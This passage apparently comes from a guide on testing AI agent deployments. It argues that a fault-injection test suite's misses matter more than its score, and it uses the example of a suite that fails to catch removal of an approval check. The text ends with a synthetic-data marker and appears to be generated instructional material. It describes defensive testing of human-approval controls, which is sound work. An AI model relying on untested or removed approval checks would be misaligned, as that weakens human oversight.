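There is no accepted standard for how high a score should be, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that teams set their own thresholds for each project. For a short list of chosen faults, which faults the suite misses matters more than the total score. A suite that catches 19 of 20 faults scores 95%, but if the one it misses is the removal of the approval check, the shop has no working test of its approvals.
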